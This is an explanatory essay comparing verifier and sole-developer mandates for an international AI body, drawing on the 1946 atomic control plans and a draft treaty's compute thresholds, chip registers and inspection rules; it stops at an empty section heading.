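# Verifier or sole developer: two mandates for an international AI body

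## What a verifier and a sole developer are

An international AI body is an organisation that states would create by treaty to govern the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. No such body with binding powers exists. Scholars, policy institutes and heads of AI companies have proposed many, and the proposals differ on whether the body would only monitor and restrict what states and companies build, or would alone have the right to build the most advanced systems.

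A body with a verifier mandate monitors, inspects and restricts AI development by states and companies. It does not itself build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). A body with a sole-developer mandate has the exclusive right to build AI beyond a set level. Both mandates respond to much the same worry. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within one state, because the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders, and that rivalry makes each state reluctant to regulate. Drafters of these mandates worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work that people can do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

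### How companies make frontier AI

A frontier model starts out as billions of arbitrary numbers. In a training run, a program feeds the model text, images and computer code, compares its predictions with the actual data, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Repeating this enough times takes thousands of specialised chips, connected in a data centre and running for weeks or months. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the system without paying for the training run. Researchers choose the data, design the model and look for methods that get more out of each chip.

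Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run requires a licence, is reserved for a single body, or is banned.

Most proposals govern AI development through compute because the other ingredients are hard to control. Researchers carry methods in their heads and model weights fit on a disk, whereas chips are physical objects. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a sole developer, points out that cloud-computing companies already track the size of the runs they host, and that a cap on compute works for any model design. It cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could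 gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, though much capital has gone into data centres since then. The chips are also concentrated in a few places, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%.

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time, though. Using figures available in 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that pace, a run that costs $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. Cheaper chips and better methods both contribute to the fall. Cheaper chips let more actors reach the threshold, while better methods let an actor build a dangerous system and stay below it. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, which seems unavoidable for any mandate that rests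 on compute, but each reduction brings more ordinary computing under the rule.

### A test for any proposal

Three questions sort a proposal, whatever name its drafters have given it:

1. Who may train a system above the threshold?
2. Who may inspect the places where such training could happen?
3. Who decides when the limit is lifted?

Proposals differ mainly in who may train models above the threshold. If only one international body may, the proposal is for a sole developer. The proposal is for a verifier if an international body has the right to check compliance and either states and companies may train above the threshold under conditions or nobody may. A total ban policed by inspectors is therefore a verifier mandate, however severe, because the body builds nothing. Many proposals fit neither class. A multinational laboratory that trains frontier models while companies continue to train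 theirs is another competitor, and an expert panel that writes assessments neither trains models nor inspects those who do.

Some proposals have two thresholds, so a drafter should apply the question at the right one. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a lower threshold, above which national authorities audit and monitor a run, and a higher one, above which the law prohibits the run by default. A drafter who looked only at the lower threshold would mistake their plan for a licensing scheme.

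Inspection matters under both mandates. An exclusive right to build is worth little if nobody checks that others refrain, because a covert project (AI development hidden from the body that is meant to detect it) would break a monopoly as well as a ban. Under MAGIC, signatory states would require cloud companies to block runs above the limit and would verify one another's enforcement. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) makes a similar point about the "island" proposed by Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, where a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. The paper argues that the plan works only if states prohibit such research everywhere else and can detect it.

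Drafters can easily leave out how the limit would be lifted, and the omission can hide a large grant of power. MAGIC would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones, go on to stronger ones only after proving those safe, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would therefore both build the systems and decide when to build stronger ones. A verifier's limit raises the same difficulty, because some person or council has to be able to say that a system once too dangerous to train no longer is, and on what evidence.

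### The acute risk period and the exit

The grounds for lifting the limit depend on its purpose. The acute risk period is the time when some actor could build AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. An exit is both the lasting condition that ends this period and the route to that condition.

The term goes back at least to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted to a strategy. Good long-run outcomes require a stable period in which people can work out, without haste, what a good future would be. The acute risk period must end first, since irreversible decisions made under time pressure would probably go catastrophically wrong. MIRI expected that ending it would require some risk-mitigating technology, and that the most likely way to get one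 soon enough was to have early AGI systems do the science and engineering. Those systems would need to be aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers intend, and should have only the minimum capability the job demands.

The phrase was first used to describe a builder ending the danger. MIRI thought the builder could be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration. The builder would have to keep its work secure, have trustworthy leadership, and hold a large enough capability lead (the distance between its systems and everyone else's, usually measured in months) to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI considered other paths possible but less probable. It has since turned towards policy and drafted an international agreement to hold off superintelligence, which is a verifier's approach. Both mandates can use the term because its definition doesn't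 specify who ends the danger or how.

A pause lasts only while someone enforces it, whereas an exit still holds after the emergency effort has stopped. A pause can weaken quickly. The agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme took effect in 2016, and in 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions. Wasil expects compliance with any AI agreement to rise and fall too. He supposes that Hogarth's island might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, depending on relations between the great powers and on how much states will spend on verification. He thinks the aim should be to use that time for research, not to delay advanced AI forever.

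That reading seems right, and it applies to a verifier as much as to a laboratory. Inspectors can hold a limit in place, but whether the danger ends depends on what else happens in the meantime. If chips and methods keep improving, more actors will be able to build the dangerous system when enforcement lapses than when it began. A pause would be hard to tell from an exit if the verification regime outlasted every government that signed it. As a practical check, a mandate provides a pause if the danger would be back a year after the inspectors left.

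### The institutional map of 2023

In an early paper on international institutions for AI, Ho and colleagues listed eight functions such institutions could perform. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. They grouped the functions into four institutions, each with precedents.

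A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance, like the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and give its members access. Its precedents include the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War. An AI Safety Project would be a large joint research effort to make AI reliable, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

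In Ho and colleagues' classification, the verifier is a Governance Organization that carries out its monitoring function. No model in the classification matches the sole developer. Ho and colleagues let the Collaborative build frontier AI but give it no right to stop others, and they assign control of inputs to the Governance Organization. Creating a sole developer would require combining the two functions and using control of inputs to reserve development for one institution. Ho and colleagues do consider some milder combinations. For example, states that accept restrictions could be rewarded with access to the Collaborative's technology. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, uses a finer division of seven models, with a separate one for enforcing standards or restrictions.

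### What people mean by an "IAEA" or a "CERN" for AI

Public debate mostly runs on two nicknames instead, and neither answers the question about training.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and verifies compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It can report violations to the UN Security Council but, as Wasil stresses, cannot punish anyone. The ban on acquiring weapons is in the treaty, so the phrase "an IAEA for AI" leaves open what states would be forbidden to do. It also leaves open how intrusive the monitoring would be. In the mildest version that Ho and colleagues describe, states report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter version, an organisation checks whether each state has adopted and enforces the right regulations. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and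 enter them. One person may use the label for a register of training runs and another for policing a worldwide ban. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the agency and the treaty separately in its title, and adds an allied development partnership.

"CERN for AI" is an even looser term. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle physics machines that none of them could afford alone. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested an AI version in 2017, and it remains unclear whether the money should go to training frontier models, to socially useful applications or to fundamental research.

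Some people use the term to mean a safety institute. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a laboratory that would test models and research their safety. It would probably not control the most capable systems. It would depend on companies for access to them, which is nearly the opposite of having a monopoly.

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" has come to mean computing capacity. The European Commission has compared its planned AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers, to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, reject the comparison because CERN rests on a treaty and is independent of any single institution, including the Commission. They want a pan-European research centre that restores Europe's technological sovereignty instead. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* likewise argues for infrastructure on which Europe could build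 its own frontier models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that the label has also been applied to ICAIN, a decentralised network for pooling compute, data and talent. None of these projects would prevent others from training AI models.

Only a third use matches the sole-developer mandate: one facility does all frontier training, and such training is prohibited everywhere else. Hogarth's island and MAGIC are both proposals of this kind. The historical CERN is a poor guide to them because its near-monopoly comes from the high cost of large accelerators, and no law forbids a rival. Several AI companies can already pay for their own frontier training runs, so an AI monopoly would have to be imposed by law.

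The table shows the test's results for six proposals. The Future of Life Institute (2024) entry includes both a monitoring agency, backed by limits on chip imports, and a central facility for frontier training.

| Proposal | Who may train above the threshold | Who may inspect | Who decides when the limit is lifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | States and companies that meet its standards | The organisation, if members agree to monitoring | The organisation, by revising its standards | Verifier |
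| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium alone | Signatory states, of one another | The consortium, for its own systems | Sole developer |
| Hogarth's island (as Wasil describes it) | The joint laboratory alone | An international verification system | In effect the member states, whose support sustains it | Sole developer |
| Agency plus "CERN" (Future of Life Institute) | The central facility | The monitoring agency | The agency supervises which models leave the facility | Both mandates combined |
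| "CERN for AI" as a safety institute (Chatham House) | Companies, as now | Researchers, where companies grant access | There is no limit to lift | Neither |
| Partnership of middle powers (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*) | The partnership, alongside its competitors | Inspection is not among its stated aims | There is no limit to lift | Neither |

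## Why the atomic energy plans of 1946 rejected inspection alone

Governments first had to choose between a verifier and a sole developer in 1946, for atomic energy, when only the United States had the bomb. In January the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

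Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) began, like most people who took up the problem, by trying to design a system of inspection. About seven weeks later, they had given up on inspection as the main safeguard. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, they concluded unanimously that a treaty against atomic weapons policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security.

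### The case against inspecting national programmes

Under inspection alone, states would promise not to build bombs but could still mine uranium and run reactors. International inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

Peaceful and military atomic programs share most of the steps from the mine to the bomb. A uranium reactor that a state runs for power also produces plutonium, which can go into a weapon. Such a reactor is legal, so an inspector has to work out what its owners intend to do with the plutonium, and they may change their minds after he leaves. Under inspection alone, everyone's safety therefore depends on the good faith of every government.

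The consultants expected rivalry to destroy good faith between states, and they called this rivalry the heart of the difficulty. Rich uranium deposits occur in few places, so states would compete for them, and each would build an industry that it could convert to making weapons. Each would also suspect the others of cheating. Because a surprise atomic attack would do so much damage, that suspicion would give even a government that signed the treaty honestly a reason to start a secret programme.

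Inspectors would also fall behind the people they inspected. Barnard and colleagues thought that an inspectorate would have to watch every stage of every route to a weapon, since no single checkpoint was reliable enough, and would have to know the work as well as the operators did. An agency that only inspected would do no research, so it couldn't recognise a factory that used a principle unknown to it. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous in 1946, but later plants might not be.

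Staffing was another problem. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant (a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the rest) would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students worked. They would be foreigners with legal immunities prying into industrial secrets, which Americans would resent as much as anyone, and some governments would bribe or threaten them. Few able scientists would want a career spent looking for evidence of bad faith, and the consultants feared that the work would attract the sort of man who had joined the prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol.

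The objection about recruitment is mostly conjecture, and the IAEA has since staffed an inspectorate for decades. The argument from rivalry is also weaker than the consultants thought. They expected rivalry to fade once no state could lawfully own ore or plants, but a government that feared its neighbours in 1946 would probably have gone on fearing them. It would then have had much the same motive to cheat a monopoly as to cheat inspectors. The main argument for a monopoly is therefore that it could have made cheating easier for other states to notice.

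The consultants called inspection a vital component of any system, and they looked for other measures that would reduce the inspection needed to a manageable amount.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The plans' remedy was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would itself carry out every activity classed as dangerous. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning enough of it into plutonium or explosive uranium, and building the weapon. The Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives.

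States and companies would keep the rest, under licence and light supervision. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and in time operate power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants wanted this range of activities to be as wide as possible, so that security would not require too much centralisation. But it could not be very wide, because the fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous ones. These would generate about as much power as the safe ones, so about half of all atomic power would belong to the Authority.

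The classification depended partly on the hope that uranium and plutonium could be denatured, meaning that adding another form of the same element would spoil them as explosives but leave them usable as fuel. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a capable state could remove the additive with great effort, and they estimated that a state diverting the fuel of one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Doubts arose at once. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press notice issued within a fortnight of publication, states that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, convened a group of the project's scientists to assess the method. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these plans written with AI in mind, concludes that denaturing in the required sense is not technically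 possible. Without it, licensed power stations would have been classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run nearly the whole industry.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge advanced. They gave the Authority the duty of redrawing it, and they thought only a body that did leading research could do so competently. The research role was also their answer to the problem of ignorant inspectors, because the people who checked a laboratory would be working scientists who could give it useful advice.

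### Why any outside activity would be a violation

If a treaty lets states mine uranium for peaceful purposes, opening a mine is not evidence of a violation, and inspectors must follow the ore through refineries and reactors until somebody misuses it. If only the Authority may mine, a state violates the treaty as soon as it opens a mine, and nobody has to prove a motive or wait for a bomb. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light", and the same reasoning applied to building a reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's plants.

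The rule against national mining makes a violation easier to judge and gives earlier warning of one. To find illegal mines, the consultants relied on the Authority's geologists, who would survey the world's deposits continuously and would need a right of access to any region. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might put its evidence to the International Court of Justice, which could ask the state concerned to admit the Authority's staff. The consultants conceded that camouflage could hide a particular operation, but they doubted that a state could hide a whole weapons programme, because it would need too many large and unusual installations to turn ore into a bomb.

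The signal comes from the ban on national activity, though, not from the Authority's ownership of the plants. If a treaty had forbidden everyone, including any international body, to mine uranium, a new mine would have been just as clear a violation. A verifier that enforces a total ban therefore gets the same benefit without building anything. The consultants needed a monopoly because they also wanted nuclear power and medical isotopes.

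The planners of 1946 also considered a total ban and rejected it. They thought that an army of inspectors could not suppress a whole field of inquiry, that trying would lead to something like a secret police, and that leaving weapons research undone would keep the world ignorant of what was possible. The last reason is the most serious, since a verifier that forbids all work in a field may not know what to look for. But they granted that the case for a total ban might be very strong if atomic energy had no use except destruction. So their choice of a developer depended on how they valued the benefits of atomic energy, as well as on what inspectors could do.

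### Why the plants would be spread among countries

An international monopoly creates a new danger, because the Authority's plants must stand on some state's territory, and that state could seize them. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend the plants. A UN guard would be little more than a token against the host country's army.

The 1946 plans proposed instead to write into the Authority's charter a plan for distributing mines, plants and stockpiles so that no country had much more than its rivals. If one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would see it happen and know what it meant. They could then take over the plants on their own territory and arm themselves, so the first state would gain little. The Authority would also keep stocks small and choose designs that were hard to convert to military use.

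Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented an amended version of the scheme to the UN that June, estimated the warning time in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably nobody would start a war with a single bomb.

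The argument works as deterrence, with two weaknesses. Deterrence protects the states that host plants and leaves the others dependent on them. If it fails, several countries start an arms race with working plants, whereas only one had them in 1946. The consultants accepted this. One of their criteria for any plan was that its collapse should leave a country such as the United States no worse placed than the others. In the terms used for AI, the Authority would have been a pause rather than an exit, because it would have held off the danger only while states respected it, and the danger would have returned within about a year of its collapse.

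### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

Baruch presented the official American proposal to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous activities but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted an early survey of raw materials, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still held its bombs.

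Baruch's best-known change concerned punishment. The consultants had relied mainly on a clear warning, after which other states would choose how to act. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, among them possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Each of the five great powers could veto such action in the Security Council under the UN Charter. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission, and he argued that a year's warning left no time for debate.

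Some delegates privately thought the clause removing the veto was unrealistic, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, considered it pointless. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could respond as they wished, even by declaring war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. That seems right for a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, but it is less obvious for one by a small state with a powerful protector, where agreed penalties might have made action short of war easier. Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

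Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed to outlaw atomic weapons first and leave the system of control for later. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, his plan gave states three months to destroy their stocks and six to pass laws punishing violations. He insisted on keeping the veto. *Atomic Energy Control* (N.Z. Press Association) reports that in July he denied wanting only national punishment, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions, and told the delegates that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

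| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | The Authority alone | The Authority owns or manages them | States, for peaceful purposes only |
| How anyone detects cheating | Surveys of raw materials, and the Authority's own expertise | The same, with an early survey of deposits | A committee under the Security Council |
| What happens to violators | Other states respond to the warning | They face fixed penalties that no veto can block | National courts punish them, and the Security Council may act, subject to the veto |
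| When the United States disarms | At a later stage, still to be negotiated | Once the controls work | Within three months |

The disagreement in the last row probably mattered more than the veto, because each government asked the other to take the irreversible step first. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a card player with two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. In this comparison, Baruch wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before any system existed that could show whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

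### From the failed talks to the IAEA

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks went on without result. The Soviet Union later complained that it had submitted rules for international control as well as a ban, and that the United States had led the opposition to them. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

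Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. American officials counted on the bomb to offset their small postwar army in Europe, and many of them believed the Soviet Union was years from having one. Secrecy made their judgement worse. In January 1946, American war planners assumed a stock of 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Better diplomacy could not have removed the underlying conflict, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses to it, and Moscow would have seen that as a threat to its survival.

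Present-day campaigners draw lessons from the episode that it can't fully support. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Later events fit that suggestion. But the Soviet objection to foreigners on Soviet soil would have blocked a strict verifier in 1946 too, and Gromyko's proposed ban failed along with Baruch's proposed monopoly. The talks show how hard it was to get any intrusive agreement between the American and Soviet governments, but they are poor evidence on whether the Authority would have worked, since no one ever set it up.

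The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. Britain tested a bomb that year, so an international monopoly would by then have had to take plants away from three governments. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker agency, to which the nuclear powers would give some of their material for peaceful use elsewhere. It opened in 1957 as the IAEA, with a mandate to promote atomic energy and to check that states did not divert its assistance to weapons. States mostly traded reactors and fuel directly with one another, and checking became the agency's most important work. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the agency inspect their compliance.

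The IAEA became a verifier because states had kept their plants, although nobody had answered the consultants' objections. It inspects national programmes in which peaceful and military work overlap, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had called hopeless. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, a poor result by the standard of 1946, when the aim was that none should. But "hopeless" looks too strong, because most countries with reactors have never built a bomb under this system.

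### How far the analogy with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe regard the episode as a rare case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. They also warn that it is a single case and list many ways AI differs. Three of these differences are directly relevant to the consultants' argument.

The consultants' plan was possible because no one could make a bomb without uranium. They said the task would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Specialised chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and they are easier to control in one respect, because only a handful of factories make the most advanced ones. But uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, whereas companies already use millions of AI chips for lawful work, so owning them can't be the violation. The violation would have to be a training run above a threshold, and an outsider would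 need some way to tell it from other computing. That threshold would also have to keep falling, while physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs.

An audit can detect stolen plutonium because some is missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. This undermines the plan to spread plants among countries as a model for AI. Other states would notice if a government seized an international data centre, but they might never learn that an engineer there had copied the weights. A state that seized a nuclear plant would still need about a year to make a bomb, whereas a state with the weights and enough chips could run the system at once. More sites would also mean more places to copy the weights from. Spreading the chips among countries might still help prevent any one host from controlling most of the world's compute.

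Even an equal division of chips might not deter a seizure. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can retaliate after any attack, and they see no comparable plateau for AI. If a lead of a few months in AI capability can grow into a decisive one, other states gain little protection from being able to start from the same position a few weeks later.

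In 1946 one government owned the whole technology and could offer to hand it over. American companies had no stake comparable to that of AI companies today, and Congress put atomic energy under a government commission that summer. Private companies in more than one country now lead in AI, and they have investors and customers to consider, so a sole developer would have to take over or shut down existing businesses. Having several developers also has an advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more equal balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union might have made a bargain easier to find, since much of the dispute was about who should give up an advantage first. States with comparable AI programmes could at least stop at the same time.

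The overlap between peaceful and dangerous work is, if anything, greater in AI, because the same model may help one user design a medicine and another attack a computer network. Governments have also not seen an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima that would convince them of the danger, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect the risk of AI accidents to be harder to grasp. The consultants' point about expertise largely applies to AI, since inspectors who do not understand current training methods will not know which data centres or experiments to worry about. This is a reason to give a verifier its own researchers, which is a much smaller step than giving it a monopoly on AI development.

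## Powers a verifier needs

A body that only monitors AI development needs information and a right of entry. If it is to restrict development too, the treaty must also set binding limits on its members and say who may tighten those limits as training methods improve and who may stop a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt at such a treaty. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has fifteen articles and a commentary on their precedents. It would ban the largest training runs in every country until the danger of catastrophe had passed, which might take decades, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this treaty does not exist, and they offer it as a goal to build towards. Their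 2026 conference version has the same limits and governing council.

### Who decides

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council appoints a Director-General, sets the budget and approves special inspections, and both members must agree to each decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks training runs and rules on research day to day. Either council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other states join as parties and may recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the council members agree on it.

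Scher and colleagues chose a council of two, the United States and China, because most frontier development happens in these countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A council of two can also change the rules quickly.

That speed disadvantages every other government. India or France would accept limits on its own companies that Washington and Beijing could rewrite without its vote. Leaving would also be difficult, because a departing state must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The draft leaves room for more council members, which would make the council more representative, but as long as it works by consensus, each new member would add another veto and slow its decisions.

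### Declarations of chips and data centres

Inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, each party has 120 days to find and register every cluster of AI chips above a set size, recording its location, the number and type of chips, and any serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The threshold is the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Clusters above it may operate only in declared facilities. Owners keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger data centre and use it remotely.

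The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that one H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At that rate, 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban starts. The owner of a hidden cluster just under the size limit could therefore evade the monitoring but would need a long time to break the ban.

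A lower size limit would be safer in theory but harder to apply. Scher and colleagues think states could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The proposed limit is already well below the size they are confident states could find.

The Technical Body would also track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and every transfer would need its approval and 14 days' notice. Factories it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap the world's yearly production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave. States outside the treaty would normally get no chips from its members, which would give them a reason to join.

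### Inspection on site

Declared facilities would accept continuous checks by resident inspectors, cameras and instruments. For undeclared sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where someone suspects a violation. Any party may request one. If the council agrees, the state concerned must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A state need not accept more than 20 such visits a year, and both it and the requesting state must approve the inspection team.

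Requiring consensus greatly weakens the power to inspect. The United States and China must both agree to an inspection, so each can block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote against it. They rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services. Each country would run its own verification, and the Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learned. This might reassure Washington and Beijing about each other, but other parties would have no right to the same information and no way to force an inspection. A drafter who wants an international verifier, rather than a bilateral agreement with a shared staff, should probably copy the convention's rule.

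The draft also obliges parties to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If a covert project is hidden inside a military base, an insider may be the only witness foreign governments can hope to hear from.

### Thresholds that the body may lower

The draft treats training runs differently according to their size. It sets a stricter limit for post-training (further training of an existing model) because many capable models are already in circulation.

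| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no permission |
| New model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run beforehand, with its code and data, and a US and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the size of models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want this margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and methods keep improving.

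By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), barely above the level at which monitoring starts. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

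A new treaty for each reduction would probably come too late. Under the draft, the Technical Body proposes changes, which council members can veto. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the thresholds, the size limit for clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Either power could therefore end an emergency reduction by doing nothing. Keeping a reduction in place until the council lifts it would be more cautious, but it would let one official close a large part of an industry and a single government keep it closed for as long as it wished. A longer emergency period might be a reasonable compromise, since 30 days is little time for two rival governments to examine a new training method and agree on how dangerous it is.

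### Authority over research

Restricting research is the other way to stop better methods from making a threshold less effective. The draft's restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The Technical Body would sort this work into controlled research, which states must monitor and report, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

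Developers of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. The presence of an unlisted technique in the training code would itself be a violation, just as the existence of a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plans.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would have to monitor more people than that, since about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people using ordinary computers to develop a new kind of AI could escape notice.

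This power interferes with ordinary freedoms more than any other in the draft. The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private. It remains unsettled whether that is compatible with free speech under the US Constitution, because in 1979 the government dropped a case that might have brought the question before the Supreme Court. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to judge a developer's safety claims.

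Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that the alternative here is worse. If methods kept improving, the thresholds would have to fall until inspectors were monitoring consumer computers. The strength of this argument depends on how long the limits must last. At the estimated threefold improvement per year, two years of open research would cut the necessary compute by a factor of nine, which a generous safety margin could absorb. Over ten years the factor would be about 59,000, which is too large for any threshold to offset.

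### The right to order a halt

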